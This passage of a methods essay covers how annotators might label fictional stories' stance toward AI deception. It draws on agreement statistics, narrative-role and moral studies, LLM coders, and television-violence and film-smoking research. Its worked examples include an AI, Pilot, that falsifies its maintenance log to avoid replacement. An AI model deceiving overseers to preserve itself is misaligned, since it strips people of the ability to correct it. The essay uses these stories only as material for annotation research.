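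*Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the role labels more fully. It reports a slightly higher overall alpha, 0.56, and the same 0.46 for English. In one example from its guidelines, the same act gets a different role depending on the writer's attitude. Annotators should code Greta Thunberg, or activists who chain themselves to trees, as a "rebel" (a protagonist) if the article portrays them favourably, and as an "instigator" (an antagonist) if it portrays them as troublemakers.

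A role coded this way can't serve as independent evidence of stance, because the coder has already judged how the writer regards the character. Coders could instead define the villain by position in the plot, for instance as whoever stands in the main character's way. That would avoid the circularity, but the villain of *Ex Machina* would then be Nathan if the coder treated Ava as the main character, and Ava if the coder chose Caleb.

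The roles "deceiver" and "conspirator" also appear only among the antagonists. An annotator who gave Mike only one role would have to either choose "rebel" and leave out the deception or choose "deceiver" and make the hero an antagonist. The guidelines did let annotators give one figure roles from more than one main group, but Mahmoud and colleagues left such cases out of the current version of the dataset. Excluding them was reasonable for a news competition that wanted one main role per mention, but in research on fictional AI it would remove many of the stories that most need a separate stance label.

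Under another rule, annotators do not code anyone who appears only in quoted speech. This keeps them from mistaking a politician's opinion for the newspaper's. But fiction often depends on dialogue, and Story 2 is entirely a speech, so the rule would leave annotators with nothing to code in it.

*Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* (2023), which covers climate news, also found low agreement among annotators about which narrative roles were present and who filled them. Even where at least two annotators agreed that an article had a particular role, they named the same figure in the same words only 41 per cent of the time. This test is strict, because "Trump" and "President Trump" would presumably count as a mismatch. Still, neither project gives much reason to expect that coders will agree on a character's role and can then infer the story's stance from it.

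### Would the moral of the story do better?

A story's moral seems closer to its stance than the AI's role does. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, define the moral as a story's implicit evaluative point of view, or why somebody told it. They had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write a one-sentence moral and two or three keywords for each of 12,924 news articles, of which 8,924 were mainly about AI.

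People who checked the keywords for 100 of the AI articles rated 96 per cent of GPT-4o's and 82 per cent of Gemini's as at least moderately relevant. Yet the two models' top ten keywords had an overlap score of only 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the difference may come from synonyms such as "caution" and "prudence", but two different morals can probably also suit the same article.

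Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than articles from China, India and the Middle East. The gap fell to 5.0 points when they controlled for tone. Cautionary morals and negative tone therefore overlap a great deal, but a coder who labelled every negative story as a warning would mislabel some of them.

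In *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026), 588 people each read a summary of one of 14 novels in one of 14 languages and wrote down its moral. The researchers then used language models to score how similar the morals for each story were in meaning. Average similarity was about 0.42 between readers in different languages and only about 0.01 higher between readers in the same language, so most of the variation was between individuals.

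That 0.42 isn't an agreement coefficient. It doesn't correct for chance, and two morals could score as similar because they share a subject, even if they give opposite advice. Wu and Piper use the example of Aesop's fable in which the ant refuses to feed the grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that those who have plenty should share it. They agree about the outcome but would give the ant's refusal opposite stance labels.

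People can also disagree about a story's moral but agree about its stance. One reader of Story 3 might say its moral is that records should be kept honestly, and another that nobody should let a machine keep the log used to decide its future. Both would label the story condemning, but a project that measured agreement on morals would count this as a disagreement.

Nearly all the language models that Wu and Piper tested produced morals that varied less across languages than people's did. For one novel, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. A model might therefore give very consistent morals but miss some of the readings that people would defend. *MORABLES* (2025), a set of fables for testing language models, lets human annotators select more than one moral for a fable to capture ambiguity, and a codebook for stance could allow the same.

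### What the story tries to make its audience feel

According to a set of university lecture notes, *Gaut, The Ethical Criticism of Art*, the philosopher Berys Gaut holds that a work shows its attitude to events through the responses it prescribes, which roughly means the feelings it tries to produce in its audience. Loud, atonal music in a horror film prescribes fear. The Marquis de Sade's novel *Juliette* invites readers to find sexual torture attractive and funny, so Gaut takes it to approve of torture. Gaut, too, separates describing a cruel character from sharing that character's attitude.

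This account explains why explicit comment can mislead. Gaut describes a novel that explicitly condemns certain sexual activities but dwells on them in a prying way that betrays titillation, which he takes to be the attitude the novel really expresses. By the same reasoning, if a story presents an AI's cunning as enjoyable for forty pages, a final paragraph calling such machines dangerous doesn't make it a warning.

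The response a work prescribes is also distinct from the one readers have. Stear, in *Meriting a Response*, gives the example of a work meant to present James Bond as suave that accidentally makes him ridiculous. In Gaut's sense, the work still prescribes finding Bond suave. Likewise, a story meant as a warning about AI still counts as one if it is so clumsy that the coder only laughs.

Stear points out that Gaut never defines "prescribe", and supplies a working definition. A work prescribes a response if it attempts to elicit that response, given all the facts relevant to its "complete interpretation". This is hard for coders to apply, because two coders who disagree about a story lack a complete interpretation of it. Ruth and Karim could each say that the award speech attempts to elicit the response that fits their own reading.

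Gaut's idea does have advantages as a question on a coding form, though. Coders could answer "What does the story encourage its reader to feel about the false log, and through which details?" The question names the act, so coders can't answer with their feelings about Pilot. They also have to cite evidence that others can check. No study seems to have tested whether coders agree more on this question than on a plain question about approval.

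The main risk is that coders will report their own reactions. A coder who fears AI may feel dread at Mike's growing power and assume Heinlein wanted her to. Both news projects guarded against a similar mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues told annotators that their own sympathies were irrelevant, and *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* told annotators to tag a politician as a hero if the article presented him as one, whether or not they agreed.

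### Works that prescribe more than one response

Stear calls works "seductive" when they are meant to produce a feeling and then make the audience ashamed of it. His main example is *Man Bites Dog*, a 1992 black comedy in which a film crew follows a charming murderer. The film invites viewers to laugh at his violence, but once the crew joins him in a sexual assault, viewers should feel ashamed of having laughed.

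A codebook could handle this film by telling coders to go by the later response. But Stear also describes works that prescribe both responses at once. In the first episode of *Black Mirror*, a kidnapper forces a prime minister to humiliate himself on live television. Viewers eager to see it happen watch a fictional public that is just as eager, and they recognise what is wrong with their curiosity while they still feel it.

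Even so, one of the two responses in a seductive work repudiates the other, so a coder can go by the repudiating response, whenever it comes, and label the work condemning. The coder needs the whole text, since an excerpt from the first half of *Man Bites Dog* would look like endorsement.

The objection is stronger for works in which neither response outweighs the other. On one plausible reading, the ending of *Ex Machina* makes the audience glad that Ava is free and horrified for Caleb, with no sign of which feeling should be stronger. On that reading, "mixed" is an accurate label. Coders should keep "unclear" for texts that give too little evidence of any attitude, such as a passage of flat narration about Agent-4 without the rest of the scenario.

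### Coding the wreck and the rescue

Stories 3 and 4 contain the same forgery, so any difference in their stance labels must come from something else. The table gives the label each cue suggests, then the answer to Gaut's question.

| Basis for the label | Story 3: the collision | Story 4: the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Unclear: Pilot contributes to the wreck, but nobody is cast as a villain | Endorsing: Pilot is the hero |
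| Motive | Condemning: Pilot wants to avoid replacement | Condemning: Pilot wants to avoid replacement |
| Outcome | Condemning: two ships collide | Endorsing: the fishing crew get home |
| Comment | Condemning: the inquiry blames the false log | Unclear: nobody judges the log |
| Prescribed response | Condemning: dismay at the log | Endorsing: relief that the log kept Pilot in service |

The label differs between the two stories on every line except motive. Pilot wants the same thing in both and doesn't know a storm is coming when it falsifies the log. A coder who relied on motive would miss the difference and label both stories condemning.

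In Story 3, three cues agree with the prescribed response, and the label would stay the same if some parts of the plot changed. For example, if the inquiry also criticised the port for letting Pilot keep its own maintenance record, more of the blame would fall on people, but the reader would still have reason to regret the false entries.

The label for Story 4 is less secure. A sceptical coder could say that the writer admires the rescue and regards the lie as a piece of luck. The best evidence against this reading is that the untested replacement would have lost the crew. This small detail gives readers a reason to be glad that the port didn't replace Pilot, and so to be glad of the false log. Without it, Pilot would still be a hero and the crew would still come home, but a careful coder might change the label from endorsing to unclear.

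## How can one tell a dispute about the story from a dispute about the label?

A coder who changes the label for Story 4 because that detail is missing is responding to the story. But coders can also disagree about the label for a story they read in exactly the same way. This happened with the two coders, here called Ana and Ben, who had to flag documents that "promote AI deception". Ana flags any story in which an AI deceives, while Ben flags only stories that approve of the deception. Both can see that Pilot lies in Story 3 and that the story condemns the lie, yet only Ana flags it.

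In a spreadsheet of labels, Ana and Ben's disagreement looks the same as Ruth and Karim's over the award speech. But Ana and Ben already agree about the story, so discussing it again won't help them. They need a clearer question, which Ruth and Karim already had when they disagreed.

### Four causes of disagreement

The award speech may be ambiguous. If it supports both Ruth's reading and Karim's, recording both labels is most accurate. A text can also be unclear because coders see too little of it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, call this "impossibility" and suggest processing the data again or removing the item. If coders were given only three sentences from the middle of the speech, processing it again would mean showing them the rest.

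Ana and Ben disagree because the codebook leaves the question open, so somebody has to rewrite it.

Coders may also apply the same clear rule differently because of their outlooks, such as a fear of AI. Telling them to set their sympathies aside, as the news projects did, probably won't remove all the difference, so a project can recruit coders with a range of views and report whether those views predict the labels.

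Finally, some disagreements are plain errors. A tired coder might label Story 3 "unclear" after skipping the paragraph in which the inquiry blames the false log. The remedy is to correct the label, and to retrain the coder if the errors continue.

Published lists of the causes of disagreement between annotators are broadly similar. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) takes three from Aroyo and Welty: the input, the guidelines and the annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, uses almost the same three but also distinguishes systematic variation from random variation. This distinction matters when the annotators are the cause, because a project should correct a coder's slips but keep a record of disagreement that comes from her outlook.

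Getting the cause of a disagreement wrong can do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues, which found that managers of annotation projects often treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If the instructions were unclear, new annotators would have disagreed just as much.

The causes of a disagreement can be hard to separate. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) sorted disagreements about names in text into ambiguity, changes in the guidelines and annotator error. The people doing the sorting had most trouble when context was missing, since they couldn't tell whether the text lacked it or the annotator lacked the background knowledge. The same disagreement could also have different causes in different projects, because a coder can only break a rule that the codebook contains. In a sentence about going to Edeka, a German supermarket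 chain, one annotator may label Edeka a place and another an organisation. The study counted this as error in its Bavarian data but said that in English it would come from a change in the guidelines.

### What kappa measures

Researchers usually begin with an agreement coefficient, and for two coders that is often Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

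Observed agreement is the share of items that both coders labelled the same way. Expected agreement is the share they would label the same way if each assigned labels at random but kept their own overall rate of yes and no.

Suppose Ana and Ben code 100 stories. They agree that an AI deceives someone in 60 of them and that 20 of those 60 endorse the deception. When asked whether each story "promotes AI deception", Ana says yes to all 60 and Ben says yes only to the 20 that endorse it. They agree on 20 yeses and 40 noes, so observed agreement is 0.60.

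By chance, Ana and Ben would both say yes to 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 of the stories and both say no to 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, so expected agreement is 0.44. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or 0.29. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the stories were very ambiguous, even though Ana and Ben interpret every story the same way.

Ana and Ben now answer two clear questions instead of the vague one, and they make some real mistakes. The act question is whether an AI in the story deceives anyone. If both say yes, they go on to the stance question, which is whether the story endorses the deception. For the table, we assume that when they disagree on either question, Ana says yes and Ben no as often as the reverse.

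| Question | Stories | Both yes | Both no | Split | Observed | Expected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it "promote AI deception"? | 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Does an AI deceive anyone? | 100 | 58 | 38 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Does the story endorse the deception? | 58 | 15 | 33 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

If these more fallible coders had interpreted the vague question as before, they would still have split on about 40 stories. With two questions, they split on 14. Most of the original dispute was therefore about the question, and the rest is about the stories. We can't tell from kappa how many of those 14 splits are slips, how many come from differences in outlook, and how many involve texts with two fair readings.

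The direction of the splits is another clue. In all 40 splits on the vague question, Ana said yes and Ben said no. Careless mistakes would normally go both ways, so a lopsided count suggests that the coders are applying different rules, or that one of them needs less evidence to say yes.

The act question will not always be the easy one. In *Causal Micro-Narratives* (Heddaya, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), three team members read news sentences containing the word "inflation". They first decided whether each sentence contained a narrative, defined as a cause or effect of inflation, and then chose its category from a list. They disagreed mostly about whether a narrative was present, and rarely about its category. Some annotators also consistently found more narratives than others.

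Coders of AI stories could have the same trouble with Pilot's remark that it "tidied" the log. Ana might count that as deception, while Ben might want firmer evidence. If so, they would disagree about the act before they considered the story's attitude, and the codebook would need a rule about how much a coder may infer.

### When to use alpha instead

Kappa in its basic form compares two coders on unordered categories, so it suited TUNA, which compared annotators in pairs. Krippendorff's alpha can handle more coders, missing labels and ordered scales. Its formula is:

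$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Johnson and colleagues used alpha for their five-point scales, where 4 versus 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5, and kappa for yes-or-no questions about events. Heddaya and colleagues let their three annotators give a sentence several categories and used a version of alpha that gives partial credit when two sets of labels overlap.

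Kappa and alpha also calculate chance agreement differently. Kappa uses each coder's own rate of saying yes, which was 60 per cent for Ana and 20 per cent for Ben on the vague question. Alpha pools their labels, of which 40 per cent are yes. Pooling raises the agreement expected by chance, so alpha for the vague question is only 0.17. The gap between kappa and alpha is another sign that the coders use the label at different rates.

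### Why rare labels lower the score

Stories that endorse AI deception are probably rare in a web corpus, and rare labels tend to produce low coefficients. Suppose Ana and Ben again disagree on 4 stories out of 100, two in each direction, but both say yes to only 2 stories and no to the other 94. Observed agreement is still 0.96. But coders who each say no 96 per cent of the time would agree on about 92 per cent of stories by chance, so kappa falls from 0.92 to 0.48.

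Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found the same pattern in real data. They took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies, and all three coded 100 texts per task. They agreed 88 per cent of the time on whether a text concerned fiscal policy and 90 per cent of the time on whether it concerned commercial issues, but alpha was 0.73 for fiscal policy and 0.37 for commercial issues. The commercial issues task was one of four in which fewer than 14 per cent of the labels were positive.

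Alpha can be negative for rare categories, as *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) points out. If Ana flags three stories in a hundred and Ben flags three different ones, they agree on 94 per cent of the stories, but kappa and alpha are slightly below zero.

Such scores reflect real disagreement, not just a quirk of the formula. In the example with a kappa of 0.48, Ana and Ben flagged six stories between them but agreed on only two, which is a problem for anyone who wants to find endorsing stories. A better objection is that the score is unstable, because kappa would rise from 0.48 to 0.65 if Ben changed his mind about one story that only Ana had flagged.

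Some researchers use an adjusted kappa, PABAK, which for a yes-or-no label is twice the observed agreement minus one. It would be 0.92 in this example, which hides how poorly the coders agreed on which stories endorse the act. A project would do better to publish the counts and to test agreement on a sample with extra stories that are likely to endorse the act.

### Finding the cause of a split

The most direct method is to ask coders for written reasons. Brei and colleagues did this for TUNA, and the explanations averaged only about 21 tokens. For Story 3, Ana might write "Pilot falsifies the log" and Ben "the inquiry blames the log". Both statements are true and compatible, so the dispute is about the label. Ruth and Karim would name different targets for the same satire, which is a dispute about the story. A coder who wrote that nobody in Story 3 criticises the log would have missed the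 paragraph where someone does.

Coders may invent reasons after choosing a label, so it helps to ask them for the passage that decided it.

A project can also show coders paired stories that differ in one cue. Stories 3 and 4 could serve as a rough pair, although they differ in more than one cue. A coder who flags both, as Ana does, is answering the act question, even if the codebook was written to pose a different one.

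Pairs can also test a coder's reasoning about stance. Karim labelled Story 1 as endorsing partly because its false log harms nobody. Suppose another version adds a docker who is injured because the log concealed a fault. If Karim changes his label to condemning and Ruth keeps hers, the codebook probably needs a rule about whether a story can condemn an act that harms nobody. If neither coder changes their label, their disagreement wasn't about harm. Coders should see the two versions well apart and mixed in with other stories, so that they don't work out what is being tested.

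Recoding the same texts after clarifying a rule tests the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues did this for one of their harder tasks, labelling texts about an adversary's domestic politics. They wrote clearer definitions, specified what to include and exclude, and added guidance for mixed cases. When they recoded the texts, alpha among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

A rise that large suggests much of the original disagreement came from the instructions. But this was one task, and the three coders had written the new rules and already seen the texts. A stronger test would have new coders label the same texts, with half the coders using the old codebook and half using the new one.

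Coders can agree well under clear rules and still miss many cases. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) describes a task similar to separating depiction from endorsement. Annotators had to distinguish German passages that use a moral value to press a demand from passages that only mention a moral value, such as a report that researchers studied child poverty. Two annotators with a checklist reached a kappa of 0.71, and an expert settled their disagreements. Three experts then rechecked the test-set passages labelled as mere mentions and found 278 more that did press a demand.

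Asking a coder to label the same story again some weeks later can help show whether the first label reflected the coder's outlook or a mistake. If Karim gives the same answer for the same reason, he probably didn't slip. Harvey and colleagues report that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-processing research measured this kind of consistency. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators were inconsistent about a quarter of the time across four tasks. A coder who changes an answer isn't necessarily careless, because the story may be ambiguous.

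### Should a project keep the disagreement?

Many projects take a majority vote and discard the other labels. Researchers who study human label variation, meaning differences between people's labels that don't come from error, object to this. Xu and Jurgens describe a growing body of work, often called perspectivism, that treats these differences as information. A majority vote can override the few annotators who know the most about the subject, or erase a reading that is common in one community and rare in another. In offensive-language research, for instance, annotators' political and racial attitudes correlate with what they label toxic.

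The argument applies well to the award speech. If six of ten coders read it as condemning the forgery and four as endorsing it, recording only "condemning" makes it look as settled as Story 3. Keeping all ten labels lets an analyst treat the two stories differently.

But coders who share a perspective can still disagree if the codebook is unclear. If a project recorded that half its coders thought Story 3 "promotes AI deception", the figure would then reflect the wording of the question, not how readers see the story. A model trained to predict each coder's labels might learn that Ana tends to see AI stories as dangerous, when she only interpreted the question differently from Ben. Xu and Jurgens list unclear tasks as a separate source of disagreement and find that existing methods rarely represent it.

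Perspectivists could fairly answer that this gives codebook writers a lot of power, because they can produce agreement by adding rules until only one answer is allowed. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category may increase agreement but make the labels less valid. A sensible compromise is to clarify the question first, stop when further rules would be arbitrary, and keep any remaining disagreement.

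Researchers can report the remaining disagreement as a range. Nakamura and colleagues propose counting every ambiguous text as a no to get a lower bound and as a yes to get an upper bound. Of the 58 stories that reached the stance question, Ana and Ben both thought 15 endorsed the deception and split on 10. If all 10 are ambiguous, the share that endorse it is between 26 and 43 per cent. Some of those splits may be slips, which would make the range wider than necessary. The range would be too narrow if Ana and Ben had agreed on labels that other careful readers would dispute.

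### Do language-model coders help?

Recent evidence suggests that language models can be about as reliable as people given the same written instructions. Nakamura and colleagues gave their 14 codebooks to 13 models. In the seven tasks where the human coders agreed more with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. In the other seven tasks, alpha was 0.28 among the human coders and 0.29 to 0.44 for the same models.

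The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. In the tasks with better agreement, a model matched one person's label about 89 per cent of the time when the other two people agreed, and only 66 per cent of the time when they didn't. The 13 models also disagreed with one another more on the texts where people disagreed. A project could therefore run several models over a corpus and send the stories they label differently to human readers.

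The models' agreement with people means little where the people barely agreed with one another. On whether a text used emotive rhetoric, one of the labels closest to stance, the three people agreed on 53 per cent of texts and alpha was slightly below zero. They had avoided training and discussion to keep the comparison with the models fair, so a practised team would probably have agreed more. None of the tasks involved judging the stance of a work of fiction.

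Johnson and colleagues compared three models' labels for narrative features with human labels. On the scales for characters and settings, the models' average alpha with the human labels was 0.71, close to the agreement among people. The models did worse on how events relate in time and cause, with a kappa of 0.56, against 0.68 among people.

Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, studied how speakers in TED talks express feelings and judgements. Their 24 student annotators didn't reach high agreement, while models came closer to the labels of a single trained linguist. That is encouraging if the linguist's reading is the right standard. A similar result for stance would show that a model can reproduce one expert's labels, but not whether other experts would agree with them.

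A model may also code well but predict poorly how readers will differ. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained to reason by being rewarded for checkable answers got worse at predicting the variation in human labels. This is compatible with the findings of Nakamura and colleagues, who compared the answers of many models rather than asking one model to predict how humans would split. It is a reason not to replace ten readers of the award speech with one reasoning model's estimate of their answers.

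### When models agree because they make the same mistake

Suppose three models all label the award speech "endorsing". Their agreement would be fairly strong evidence if each reached that answer independently, but the second and third labels add very little if all three models tend to take praise literally.

Models do share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

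Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much this matters when models vote on which of two responses is better. They measured the correlation between models' errors, written ρ, and used it to calculate how many independent judges a group of n models is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

The main group consisted of ten judges, made by running five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent on one test set, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

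Combining six leading models with five small ones raised the effective number to 3.8, but a majority vote of all eleven was slightly less accurate than a vote of the three leading models alone. More independent evidence doesn't guarantee a better answer if it comes from weaker coders.

The reasons for shared errors are less clear. Models may learn from much of the same text, and developers may train them in similar ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. Its suggested causes include over-literal reading and unstated conventions, but its data couldn't separate them. An unstated convention would again be a codebook problem, since a model can't follow a rule that human coders know but nobody wrote down.

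When labelling stance, models trained to disapprove of deception may all find disapproval in stories that contain none. They could then reach a very high alpha while mislabelling the same stories. A project could check for this by having the models label stories that trained people have already coded with written reasons. Stories that divide careful human readers but get the same label from every model would be the most suspicious, since Nakamura and colleagues found that models usually disagree more on texts that divide people.

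## How have researchers of screen violence and smoking coded acts and attitudes?

Coders can agree perfectly on a label that has nothing to do with influence, so testing whether a label tracks influence requires evidence about the audience. Researchers who study violence on television and smoking in films have collected such evidence for decades. Their audience is human, mostly children and teenagers, but they too have had to distinguish the acts a story depicts from the attitude it conveys towards them. Hwang (2001) illustrates the problem in *Violence on American Television* with *The Terminator* and *Schindler's List*. Both films contain a great deal of killing, and a coder who only counts acts can't tell the film that glamorizes violence from the one that shows the devastation it causes.

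### Recording violence and its context separately

In 1994, researchers at four American universities began the National Television Violence Study with $3.3 million from the cable television industry. They recorded more than 8,000 hours of programmes from 23 channels over three years, according to an encyclopedia article, *National Television Violence Study*.

Their coders counted an act as violent if one living being used or credibly threatened physical force against another and meant to cause physical harm. This definition excludes accidents, such as a hunter tripping and shooting a friend. An act label for AI deception also needs to require intent, because an AI that gives wrong information by mistake hasn't deceived anyone.

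The coders recorded the context of the violence under separate headings. Before coding began, the researchers reviewed studies of how television violence affects viewers and picked eight features that seemed to make harm more or less likely. The table lists these features with the coders' median agreement in the third year, which Hwang reports in a master's thesis that reuses the data.

| Feature | Expected effect on viewers | Agreement |
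|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | Viewers learn more aggression from attractive perpetrators | 0.74 (whether the character is good or bad) |
| Motive | Justified violence increases aggression, and unjustified violence can reduce the risk | 0.91 (whether the act is justified) |
| Weapons | Guns and knives increase aggression | 0.93 |
| Extent and gore | More of either increases aggression | 0.89 and 0.91 |
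| Realism | Realistic violence increases aggression and fear | 0.93 |
| Reward or punishment | Reward or impunity increases aggression, and condemnation reduces the risk | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Harm and pain | Showing the victim's suffering reduces the risk | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Humour | Jokes can increase aggression and make viewers callous | 0.90 |

The list includes versions of all four cues to a story's stance: role, motive, outcome and comment. The researchers recorded each feature because they had evidence that it changed how viewers responded, not to work out what a programme's makers thought of violence.

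The Evangelist's *Dying to See Dying on TV* quotes Marty Franks, a senior vice-president of CBS, who complained that the study was "simply counting acts of violence without taking dramatic context into account". He said that the same method had once made an anniversary show of the comedy *Laugh-In* the most violent programme of its year. Franks was right that one headline figure, the share of programmes containing any violence (61 per cent in the third year), ignores context, but he overlooked the eight features. He also seems to have assumed that comedy makes violence harmless, while the researchers had evidence that it could do the opposite.

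Separate headings are also useful because one feature can matter for several kinds of harm. The researchers were concerned that viewers might learn aggression, grow callous or become afraid, and graphic violence could contribute to all three. Someone studying fear could therefore weight the features differently from someone studying imitation, without coding the programmes again.

### Coding a theme for the whole programme

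The coders judged whether violence was justified in each interaction between a perpetrator and a victim, looked for jokes, rewards and punishments in each scene, and decided at the end whether the whole programme had an anti-violence theme.

A programme had an anti-violence theme if it presented alternatives to violence, had its main characters repeatedly discuss the damage violence does, emphasised the victims' pain and suffering, or made the punishments for violence clearly outweigh the rewards throughout the plot. A coder can check each of these without first deciding what the implied author believes.

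If adapted to deception, the tests would probably pick out Story 3, in which an inquiry traces a collision to the false log. They would miss the award speech in Story 2, even if it is meant as condemnation, because none of them covers irony.

Fewer than 5 per cent of violent programmes had an anti-violence theme. The coders recorded only whether that theme was present, so a programme without it could show a favourable attitude to violence, a mixed one or none. The researchers based their view that television tends to present violence as acceptable mainly on the other measures. For example, 71 per cent of violent scenes contained no remorse, criticism or penalty.

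### Did the coders agree?

Each year the project trained more than 50 undergraduates with about 40 hours of classes and 20 hours of practice before they began coding. The encyclopedia article reports agreement of 80 per cent or higher on nearly all measures.

The coders had some trouble counting acts. They had to start a new interaction whenever the perpetrator, the victim or the type of act changed, and in a typical test only 68 per cent of coders came within a fifth of the most common count. Coders would have the same trouble with Pilot, since they could count one deception for the whole log or one for each false entry. A yes-or-no label for the act avoids this problem.

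The coders agreed better on whether an act was justified (0.91) than on whether the perpetrator was good or bad, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to code stance. The codebook defined justified violence as violence that the plot portrays as morally correct, which is close to endorsement of a single act. The 0.91 may not be corrected for chance agreement. In Hwang's data, about 29 per cent of the violence by clearly good or clearly bad characters was justified, so a rough correction would lower the figure to about 0.78, which is still good. However, these coders had far more training than most, and the stance of an action series is usually plainer than that of a story like *Ex Machina*.

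The median of 1.0 for anti-violence themes is much weaker evidence. It comes from tests on 20 programmes. Fewer than 5 per cent of violent programmes had such a theme, so 20 violent programmes would contain about one or none. Coders who always answered "no" would have agreed almost perfectly.

Hwang's own analysis gives a further reason to record role and justification separately. She compared 4,731 violent interactions started by good characters with 7,200 started by bad ones. The plot justified 64 per cent of the good characters' violence and 5 per cent of the bad characters'. A coder who inferred justification from role would usually be right about the bad characters but wrong about more than a third of the good characters' violence. Good and bad characters didn't differ noticeably in how often their violence came with humour, rewards or an anti-violence theme.

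### Do smoking heroes matter more than smoking villains?

Researchers of smoking in films have tested whether a character's morality changes how the character's smoking affects an audience. Tanski, Stoolmiller and colleagues (2009), in *Movie Character Smoking and Adolescent Smoking*, surveyed 6,522 American adolescents by telephone, measuring their exposure to films at four points over two years. The team classified film characters by type, such as good or bad, and recorded which ones smoked, so they could estimate how much smoking by each type of character an adolescent had seen.

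According to Fox News' *Movie Characters Sway Adolescent Smoking*, 14 per cent of the good characters and 23 per cent of the bad ones smoked. Over two years, 16 per cent of the adolescents in the study started smoking. Seeing characters smoke roughly doubled the odds of trying smoking, after the team allowed for age, school performance, sensation-seeking and having friends or family who smoked.

Each instance of smoking by a villain was more strongly associated with adolescents starting to smoke than each instance by a hero. But adolescents saw far more smoking by good characters, so the net effect was similar, as Tanski explained in a comment that Dartmouth (2014) reprinted. Similarly, if a training corpus contained far more stories that condemn AI deception than stories that endorse it, the condemning stories could have more influence in total even if each one had less.

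MDedge's *Movie Villains Who Smoke More Influential on Teens* reports on an earlier analysis by Tanski and her colleague James Sargent. Every 20 exposures to smoking by villains raised the odds of starting to smoke by 30 per cent, and every 20 exposures to smoking by mixed characters raised them by 16 per cent. The result for good characters wasn't statistically significant. A project that fixed its labels based on those results might have left out smoking by heroes, but by the time of the 2009 paper, Tanski was telling reporters that the type of character didn't matter.

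### What a survey can't separate

Tanski and colleagues observed what adolescents watched and did, without assigning them films. Such a study can show that exposure came before smoking and that the link remains after adjusting for the factors they measured. It can't show that the same adolescents would have smoked less if the films had contained no cigarettes. It also can't show that a character's badness caused any difference in smoking, because smoking villains may appear in darker films that attract a different audience.

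In *Movie Smoking and Youth Initiation* (2012), Farrelly, Kamyab and colleagues began with 1,511 young people in New York State and followed them for three years, though only 632 took part in the last survey. The team gave each participant one score for the smoking in the films they had seen and another for the sex, violence and swearing. The two scores predicted smoking about equally well, but their correlation was 0.995, so the team couldn't tell their effects apart. Both scores rise whenever somebody sees another film with adult content, which probably explains much of the correlation.

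The team also checked whether exposure to on-screen smoking predicted how often participants hit, slapped or shoved people. They expected no link but found one. Seeing characters smoke is unlikely to make people violent, so the smoking score probably also reflected something else, such as violence in the same films or a liking for risk.

The evidence that smoking in films has some effect on whether adolescents start smoking is fairly good. Hassanein, Barker and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Smoking and Vaping in Films on Smoking and Vaping*, combined 11 studies that had followed 28,554 adolescents over time. Those with high exposure were about 40 per cent more likely to start, although the size of the effect varied a good deal between studies. Hassanein and colleagues think the link is causal, partly because risk rose with exposure in most of the studies, and partly because other research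 has found a stronger link among adolescents who were otherwise unlikely to smoke. But most studies only added up the smoking in the films each participant had seen, so they support an effect of depicting smoking but provide little evidence about the effect of a film's attitude towards it.

Experiments can separate the two, and Farrelly and colleagues describe some small ones. Shmueli and colleagues showed people film clips with smoking, or the same clips with the smoking digitally removed. Watching the original clips was associated with smoking during a break in the session, but watching the edited ones wasn't. Shadel and colleagues studied the motives portrayed for smoking and found that their effect depended on the viewer. Scenes that presented smoking as sociable raised the risk of smoking among young people not previously at risk, while scenes that presented it as relaxing raised it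 among those who already were. These experiments measured only short-term responses, and neither compared disapproving portrayals of smoking with approving ones.

Without such a comparison, some researchers assume that condemnation does little good. *Smoking in film in New Zealand* argues that any smoking on screen could make it seem normal to young viewers, even in a film with a strong anti-smoking message. In at least three scenes in its sample, somebody reprimands a smoker, but smoking still looks rebellious or inevitable. The argument is plausible, given that some viewers admired Archie Bunker in a programme meant to mock him. But the researchers didn't test their interpretation of the scenes on an audience.

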